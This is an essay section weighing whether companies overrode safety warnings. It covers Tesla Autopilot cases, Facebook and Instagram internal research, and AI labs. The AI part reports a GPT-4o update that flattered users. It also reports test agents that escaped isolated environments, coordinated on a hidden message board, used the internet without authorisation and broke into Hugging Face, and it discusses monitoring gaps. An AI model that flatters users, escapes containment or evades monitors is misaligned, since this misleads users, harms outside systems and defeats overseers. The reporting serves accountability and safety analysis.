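Reuters also interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former employees who had labeled driving videos. Four of the former employees said staff had worked long hours before public demonstrations, mapping routes and training the software on particular hazards so that it would look more capable than it was. These preparations resemble Uber's before its chief executive's ride. The accounts are evidence of pressure to impress people, but not that anyone rejected a safety warning.

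### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), and the case went to trial in Miami. On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Together these amounts are 33% of the total, which implies that the jury valued the harm at about $129 million.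 The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. An expert they had hired recovered this evidence from the car, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

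Cross-examined testimony is generally stronger evidence than anonymous quotes in a newspaper. But each side chooses what to present, and jurors may be subject to hindsight bias and do not explain their verdict. The Benavides verdict does not establish that Tesla rejected eye tracking to save money, or that eye tracking would have made McGee look up in time.

Other courts have reached different conclusions about Autopilot. Juries in California cleared Tesla in two trials in 2023. That November, a Florida judge found reasonable evidence that Musk and other managers had known Autopilot was defective before driver Jeremy Banner died in 2019, but in 2025 an appeals court barred Banner's family from seeking punitive damages. Tesla settled a lawsuit over the 2018 death of Walter Huang just before trial and kept the terms confidential. Such settlements keep evidence from being tested in public, perhaps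 including the most damaging evidence, which gives a company the strongest reason to settle. Former employees may also give biased testimony because they resent Tesla or still own its shares.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the Benavides verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court not to create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", which would have described eye tracking in 2019. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share.

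The plaintiffs answered in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is still pending, as are dozens of similar lawsuits in other courts.

Tesla's handling of driver monitoring comes close to overriding a safety warning, although the motive is unproven. Developers reportedly identified the hazard of driver inattention in 2015, and the NTSB did so publicly in 2017. Tesla's leaders knew about eye tracking and declined to use it, and people later died in crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided. Musk's initial rejection of eye tracking was arguably a contested engineering judgment. Tesla's silence after 2017 is harder to defend, because it could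 have sent the NTSB any test results showing that eye tracking didn't work.

### The removal of radar

In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would stop putting radar in new cars and rely on cameras. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* cites a 2023 Washington Post report that several engineers had tried to warn Musk against this and that he had overruled them. They reportedly feared crashes when rain or sunlight blinded the cameras.

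Radar measures an object's relative speed directly and can work in fog, dust and glare. Sterling Anderson, who once ran the Autopilot program, made this argument in October 2026 and called relying on cameras alone almost dogmatic, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. Anderson knows the subject well, but he now works for General Motors, which is developing a rival system with radar.

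In private messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed. He thought ordinary radar made the car less safe by adding noise. Radar can falsely indicate an obstacle, and the software then has to choose between the radar and the cameras. If it follows the radar, the car may brake for nothing, but if it usually follows the cameras, the radar adds little. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, told Musk that better radars were already available and says he got no answer on that point.

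Complaints about "phantom braking" rose sharply after Tesla removed radar, although the removal should have reduced needless braking if radar had been causing it. NHTSA received at least 107 complaints from November 2021 to January 2022, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months, according to TechYes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*. The regulator later found that some of Tesla's data matched the timing of the switch to cameras, though it noted that complaints coincided with publicity about the problem.

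Removing radar may well have temporarily worsened phantom braking, but the effect on safety seems to have been small. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars and no collisions. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph before the driver pressed the accelerator. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and NHTSA recorded three incidents in the first half of 2026 before closing the case that June.

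Poor visibility is a more serious concern, and much closer to what the engineers reportedly predicted. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that camera visibility was degraded, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla told the agency that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall.

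The nine crashes don't show how much radar would have helped, because the agency has not published a comparison with similar cars that had it. Radar did not guarantee safety. McGee's 2019 model was built before Tesla dropped radar, and NHTSA found frontal crashes on Autopilot across every version of Tesla's hardware.

Tesla's own analysis, an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", may be more informative. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded all communications and test records behind it. According to the agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the document appears relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar caught dangers that cameras missed. That is a reasonable guess, but the document's contents and date are not public. If an engineer wrote it before May 2021, it could be the warning that Musk reportedly overruled.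 If it was written later, it could only show what Tesla learned after the decision.

NHTSA also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed its alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla had until August 12 to respond.

On the public evidence, removing radar was a contested engineering judgment. Engineers reportedly warned of a hazard and Musk overruled them, but his recorded reasons were technical. Leaving out radar saves money on every car, but no public document shows that cost decided the matter. The tests that NHTSA has requested from before and after the 2021 switch could change this assessment, especially if they show that Tesla knew its cars would be less safe in glare or fog and removed radar anyway.

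## Facebook and Instagram in leaked research

Since 2021, journalists have reported on Facebook's research into its own products. The company, which renamed itself Meta that year, employed data scientists and survey researchers to find out whether its ranking systems and apps harmed people. They posted findings and proposals on internal message boards, where colleagues could reply, and briefed executives. Frances Haugen, a data scientist, copied thousands of pages before she left and gave them to US regulators and The Wall Street Journal. The files often contain both a warning and the response to it, while the public records on Uber, Cruise and Tesla mostly do not.

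### What the 2018 ranking change rewarded

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts on a user's home page, would favor "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal memos that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

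Facebook measured success in points: one for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then applied multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Before multipliers, an argument with 20 significant comments counted as much as 600 likes.

Facebook put together the first version in just over a month so that it would be ready by the end of 2017, according to an internal note that CNN quotes. The company told CNN that it had done a lot of research and tested various versions before launch. But one employee had asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the News Feed with more controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of a Washington Post investigation.

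The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved.

### What staff found about angry posts

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed Facebook to complain that its new ranking rewarded his company's most divisive posts. Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were far too common among reshared posts.

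In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to shift from 50% negative posts to 80%. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks on opponents, so their complaints are weaker evidence than the company's data. Later that year, data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

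Critics of the coverage have a fair point about the angry face, because every emoji reaction had the same extra weight. The Cato Institute notes that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that The Washington Post misinformed its readers about the weighting. However, the effect on particular posts matters more than the totals. A political post that drew mostly angry reactions still got five points for each one.

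It is much harder to show that the ranking change made societies angrier. Facebook's spokesman said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought the algorithm had begun to change by mid-2017.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Data scientists concentrated on reshares. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer neither follows nor is friends with the person who first posted the item. Others later focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts the algorithm predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

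Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Stepanov's memo is unusually good evidence of motive because she wrote it at the time, for colleagues, and named MSI, the measure the company used to track engagement. However, the memo is her summary, not Zuckerberg's words, and MSI did not measure revenue. Facebook had publicly presented MSI as a measure of what was good for users, so Zuckerberg could have believed that he was protecting them. But by 2020 his own data scientists had told the company that MSI rewarded harmful posts, and Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue that year from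 advertising, which depends on users' attention.

Facebook staff proposed reducing the weight of reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. The recorded reason was caution about treating some emotions differently from others, not lost engagement. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of reactions to one and a half times that of a like, and it eventually cut the angry face's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

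In that case, the fix did the company no measurable harm. The reshare fix might still have done some, because reshares and comments contributed far more to the engagement figures. But the result suggests that managers may have overestimated how much the company would lose by making its products safer. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

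### Ethiopia and Myanmar

When Stepanov met Zuckerberg, Facebook was already reducing the reshare boost in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Myanmar's army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. The next year, Facebook conceded that it had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence there.

Facebook therefore considered the fix worth the loss of engagement in Myanmar but not in most of the world. This was arguably reasonable, because a viral rumor is more dangerous where people are already killing each other. Cost may also have mattered, since advertisers presumably pay much less to reach users in Myanmar than in the US, but Hagey and Horwitz do not report a document in which Facebook gives this reason.

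The Myanmar case is strong evidence that Facebook acted late and relied too much on removing harmful posts after its algorithm had spread them, in places where it had few moderators. It is weaker evidence that Facebook overrode a warning about violence, because Stepanov's memo concerned expanding the fix to other countries and subjects, and the refusal to do so has not been linked to any particular outbreak of violence.

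### What Instagram's researchers asked teenagers

The best-known sentence in the files is from a 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted it and explained that the slide summarized research on girls who had such issues.

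In the survey behind the slide, each Instagram user got six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had experienced certain problems in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Users who said yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about one of their problems, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact.

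The slide's figure therefore applies only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. According to Facebook's published notes on the slides, fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered the question about body image. They weren't a random sample, and even in a random sample of 150 people, a result of 32.5% would be compatible with a true figure from about 25% to 40%.

Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, complained that the Journal had left out the answers about other problems. These are the figures for teenage girls, with the share who answered "worse" on body image and suicidal thoughts calculated from the other two answers:

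| Problem the girl reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

Of 12 problems, body image was the only one that more girls said Instagram had made worse than better. The Journal should have included this important context. But Facebook acknowledged in its own notes that the survey measured perceptions and could not show cause and effect. If that limitation makes the body-image result unreliable, the encouraging results are unreliable too, and Raychoudhury can't use them to show that Instagram helps lonely teenagers.

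Another slide suggested that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. The survey had asked whether teenagers had felt certain things in the past month, including "feeling like you wanted to kill yourself", and then whether any of those feelings started on Instagram. Facebook explained in its notes on that presentation that the graph left out everyone who had a problem but said none had started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 of about 2,600 teenagers said they had suicidal thoughts that began on the app.

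A third slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this was "unprompted". The finding came from focus groups of 40 teenagers whom Facebook had recruited because they were struggling. The discussion guide included a question about how social media can make someone's mental health worse, so some of the criticism must have been prompted.

Facebook's objections don't apply equally to all of its research. The two presentations it released were from 2019. In 2021, the company surveyed tens of thousands of people and compared their answers with its own records of what they had seen on Instagram. That larger study would be much better evidence, but Facebook did not release it with the presentations.

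### How colleagues answered Instagram's researchers

In early 2021 the researchers reported that sharing or viewing filtered selfies made people feel worse, and suggested that Instagram promote "fun" filters over beautifying ones. They also wanted it to show teenagers fewer celebrity posts about fashion, beauty and relationships and more posts from close friends. One employee replied by asking whether Instagram wasn't mostly about celebrities. An executive who has since left wrote, "People use Instagram because it's a competition."

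Both replies were about what attracts people to the app, so teenagers' use of it was what was at risk. Teenagers mattered to the company because about 22 million of them logged on to Instagram in the US each day, compared with five million on Facebook. But neither reply was a decision or mentioned growth or revenue. A former researcher came closer to naming a commercial motive, telling Wells and colleagues, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses." This fits the incentive theory well, although it is one person's view of many colleagues.

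Instagram adopted one idea that teenagers had asked for. In focus groups, they said the public count of likes on their photos made them anxious. The company tested hiding the counts, under the name Project Daisy, and found no improvement in well-being. In May 2021 it gave users the option to hide them anyway, after executives told Zuckerberg that the press and parents would approve.

The rejected fixes might not all have worked. The researchers' ideas about celebrities and filters were plausible, but so was hiding likes, which didn't help as hoped when Instagram tested it in Project Daisy. The project also shows that publicity can push a company toward measures that look protective, whether or not they are.

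### Later testimony and unsealed documents

Haugen told a Senate committee in October 2021 that Facebook's choices were "disastrous for our children", according to Christian Headlines' *‘Facebook Knows’ That Instagram Is Toxic for Teenagers, Whistleblower Tells Senators*. The documents she leaked are stronger evidence than her conclusions, because readers can examine them and may reach a different view.

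In November 2025 a court unsealed parts of a brief by school districts suing Meta and other companies. The brief described Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

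The school districts call this causal evidence, and an experiment is better evidence than asking girls how they think Instagram affected them. But people who give up Facebook usually know it, and may report feeling better because they expect to. According to Legal Reader, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome this problem, and that it ended because they couldn't. That is a legitimate scientific reason to stop, but it would be more convincing if Meta had tried again with a better design.

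The same brief cites testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety, that the company suspended accounts for prostitution and sexual solicitation only at the 17th violation (KOAA). She called this a very high threshold by any standard in the industry. Her testimony concerns a written rule rather than contested psychology, so it should be possible to check it against Meta's records.

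Arturo Béjar worked on safety at Facebook as an engineering director until 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021. He testified at a 2026 trial that internal research had found young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. At the same trial, the states suing Meta produced an internal document showing that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature the head of Instagram had publicly promoted. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) describes the testimony and the document as central to the states' case.

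### The 2026 verdicts and the settlement

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, imposed a $375 million penalty after finding that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. The total of $942 million is about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, based on figures in WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

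In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a woman who had used their apps compulsively since early childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta is responsible for 70% of the award. Meta appealed the verdict in July and has said it would appeal the New Mexico order.

A much larger case, brought by 29 states, went to trial in Oakland on August 18. Eight days later Meta settled with 51 states and territories, and the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other big social media companies accept similar protections for young users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The California Attorney General's office also puts the maximum at $17 billion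 over ten years. The guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year, about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit.

Meta also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day, lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent objects, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*, Tennessee had claimed in a separate trial that Zuckerberg dismissed a proposal to ban such filters. Under the settlement, Meta will also hide like counts on teenagers' posts, although Project Daisy found no benefit from hiding them.

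Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the agreement also meant Zuckerberg would not face cross-examination in the case. He could have explained under oath why he resisted particular fixes.

Roughly 1,200 school districts are suing social media companies, and Meta settled the first of those cases due for trial in May, as Reuters reported. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech, and the company said it would appeal (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026)).

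The verdicts are evidence that jurors who heard both sides thought Meta had acted badly. They don't settle the scientific question, because a jury in a case like the one in Los Angeles decides only whether a product harmed one person.

### Is social media harmful to teenagers?

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt believe that social media has damaged many teenagers' mental health, but studies from the Oxford Internet Institute found little correlation between social media use and depression. Facebook's executives often cited those studies in public instead of the company's own research. Facebook had donated to a researcher at the institute, but Andrew Przybylski, who led the studies, said he had received no money from the company.

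Both sides could be partly right, because an average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a minority. *Teen Talk* (2024) found that benefits and drawbacks can coexist and that the balance varies between teenagers. The teenagers mentioned Instagram more than other platforms in connection with body shaming. Facebook's researchers similarly considered social comparison manageable for most teenagers but worried about the rest.

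This makes the last of the five questions difficult to answer for Instagram. Staff identified a hazard, executives saw the research, and the company left the app's core features largely unchanged. But nobody has shown how many teenagers would have been healthier if Instagram had accepted the researchers' proposals. Haugen and the plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which documents to make public, and they had little reason to choose ones in which a manager heard about a problem and fixed it.

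### Did the leaks discourage research?

Companies that study whether their products cause harm give critics evidence and are easier to sue than companies that don't. In 2021 Facebook told two senators that it kept its research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. Five years later, prosecutors and plaintiffs were reading that discussion to juries. A sensible lawyer would now advise a rival company to do less of this research, or at least to put fewer of its findings in writing.

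In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched virtual reality for Meta, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children using its headsets. They and other whistleblowers alleged that Meta's lawyers began screening sensitive studies after Haugen's leak. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had continued to approve studies of young people's safety.

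Meta ended Project Mercury before Haugen leaked anything, which complicates this account. If the school districts are right about why, the company was already willing to drop unwelcome research even without pressure from publicity. There is no public count of Meta's studies before and after 2021 that would show whether the leaks made a difference.

Under the August settlement, Meta will help establish an independent foundation for research on social media and share data from users who consent, according to IAPP. Outside scientists would then not need Meta's managers to approve their questions. They will still have to work out whether teenagers who share their data resemble those who don't, since the ones in the most trouble may be the least likely to agree.

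## AI laboratories in insider accounts and incident reports

Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of Facebook's research, but outsiders have much less evidence about the companies that build large AI models. Journalists have seen a few internal messages and interviewed employees, many of whom would not give their names. Much of the rest of the evidence comes from reports the companies wrote about their own failures.

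### Bard and GPT-4o

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". They launched their own chatbot, Bard, the following March. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg story based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes how employees reacted when Google asked them to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving advice would probably kill or seriously injure someone. In February an employee had posted a plea not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the post.

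Members of Google's responsible innovation group then concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and should not launch yet. Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, overruled them, according to people familiar with the decision. Gennai replied that the decision was not solely hers, and said she had added to the list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders, who then approved a limited "experimental" launch with disclaimers and stronger guardrails.

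The evidence of competitive pressure is fairly strong. In December Gennai had told the group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored its products on readiness, and she suggested that 80 or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Feynman described a similar shifting of standards at NASA. But the Bard case fails the last of the five questions, because Bloomberg did not report any accident that Bard caused, and few people would rely on a chatbot's advice to land a plane. Some employees also thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

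Three people told The Washington Post, whose story the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured in 2024 to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The tests were the company's first big chance to apply a new protocol for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the tests into one week despite complaints from employees.

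A representative of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". He and company leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The results could have changed which version people got, though probably not the launch date.

Both sides agree that the schedule compressed the tests, so this is good evidence of production pressure. But the employees who complained expected the model to pass, so it isn't evidence that a warning about the model was overridden.

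### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. AI researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new measure, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of its main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

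The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for it before release. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later admitted was "the wrong call".

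The user trial was particularly bad at detecting this problem because it measured what people liked. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do well in such a trial, so the update did well for the same reason that the training had gone wrong. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged its ranking system by comments and reshares, which angry posts attracted. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

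By OpenAI's account, the testers felt that something was off but did not name a hazard, so this case fails the first of the five questions. That account is the only evidence of how vague the testers were, and it doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor. Wanting users to like a product is a commercial motive, but the company could sincerely have taken their approval as a sign that the model was better. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative.

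### Missed chances before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People at OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the tests or supervise them better.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees thought the company was not monitoring its tests properly | Executives reportedly said the tests had to go as fast as possible |
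| Late May | A team saw unauthorized messages and internet access | Leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know about the messages |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | The models' activity caused an outage | Security staff repaired the system, and tests resumed |
| July 19 | Another alert went off | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

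In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent, a copy of a model working on a task by itself, using an improvised message board. The team also saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. One team therefore knew about the problem, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this as the point at which OpenAI "knew". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board was not apparent to the leaders who responded to the July outage, but it doesn't say whom the team told. The team may have raised a warning that went no further, or may not have realized that it had seen anything dangerous.

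The decision on June 27 is harder to excuse. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. Staff therefore had a fairly precise idea of the hazard when they decided the test did not need to stop.

The public record does not give their reason. They may have felt pressure to finish the test, or they may have found the behavior unsurprising in models with strong hacking skills. If they had heard about the events of late May, they may also have begun to see such behavior as normal, as Vaughan's theory would predict. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test, which suggests that the on-call staff may have been unsure of their authority.

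After the July outage, security staff closed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the affected system, but the company did not yet understand the behavior behind the fault. The agents broke into Hugging Face within about a week of the tests resuming.

OpenAI's leaders seem to have been unaware of the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own models were responsible.

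### The emails about monitoring

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring were apparently not alone. Frenkel and colleagues also reported that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

OpenAI later confirmed that this monitoring was missing, as the employees had warned. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

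This is a close match, but OpenAI's claim may be too favorable to the monitoring software. After the attack, the company used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, so the version available in the spring might have missed more. A day's notice is also much less than the two weeks the June 27 alert gave OpenAI, and staff who let a test continue after one alert might have done the same after another.

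No public evidence shows that anyone hurried this test to meet a release deadline. Executives reportedly wanted fast tests so that models could come out on time, but the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part. A rush to release models could still explain why the company had not extended monitoring to all of its tests.

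Google, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, according to DT Next. Ignored warnings may have contributed to some of these escapes too, but the escapes make it less certain that OpenAI would have avoided the attack if its executives had answered the emails differently.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company had internal channels for safety concerns and recognized "a need to move faster" on security. The article does not quote him denying that the emails existed.

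OpenAI's statements about the earlier signs are not quite consistent. In its technical report, OpenAI said that some of them "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its public summary it said that they "should" have, as a LessWrong commentator pointed out in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Both statements include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight is a reasonable defense of the team that saw something odd in May, but a poor defense of the answer to the emails, because the employees had described the gap in monitoring months in advance. It is not much better as a defense for June 27, when a tool had already flagged the activity as suspicious.

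OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which was not the case before the Challenger launch.

### Anonymous employees and company reports

The two employees spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorized them to discuss sensitive matters. They could be wrong that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards, because they might not know about every change in a large company. The Times paraphrased the executives' reply instead of quoting it, and an executive who asks for quick tests has not necessarily refused to monitor them. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. This doesn't make the reporting wrong, but it is another reason to want to see the emails themselves.

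OpenAI controlled most of the other evidence. It asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the part of the incident from July 7 to 13. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

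The investigators therefore had good access to what the agents did. But the emails, the May observation and the June 27 decision all came before July 7. The client set the scope, as Cruise did for the law firm it hired, and that scope largely excluded the management decisions that matter most here.

OpenAI's public summary mentions the May observation but leaves out the June 27 decision, which Sabin found in its longer technical report. The company deserves some credit for publishing that decision at all. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier the same week, so investigators may eventually obtain the emails and on-call records.

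### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

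Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three said that they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and top executives. They also said that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and then told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

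OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers after an investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. In the same statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

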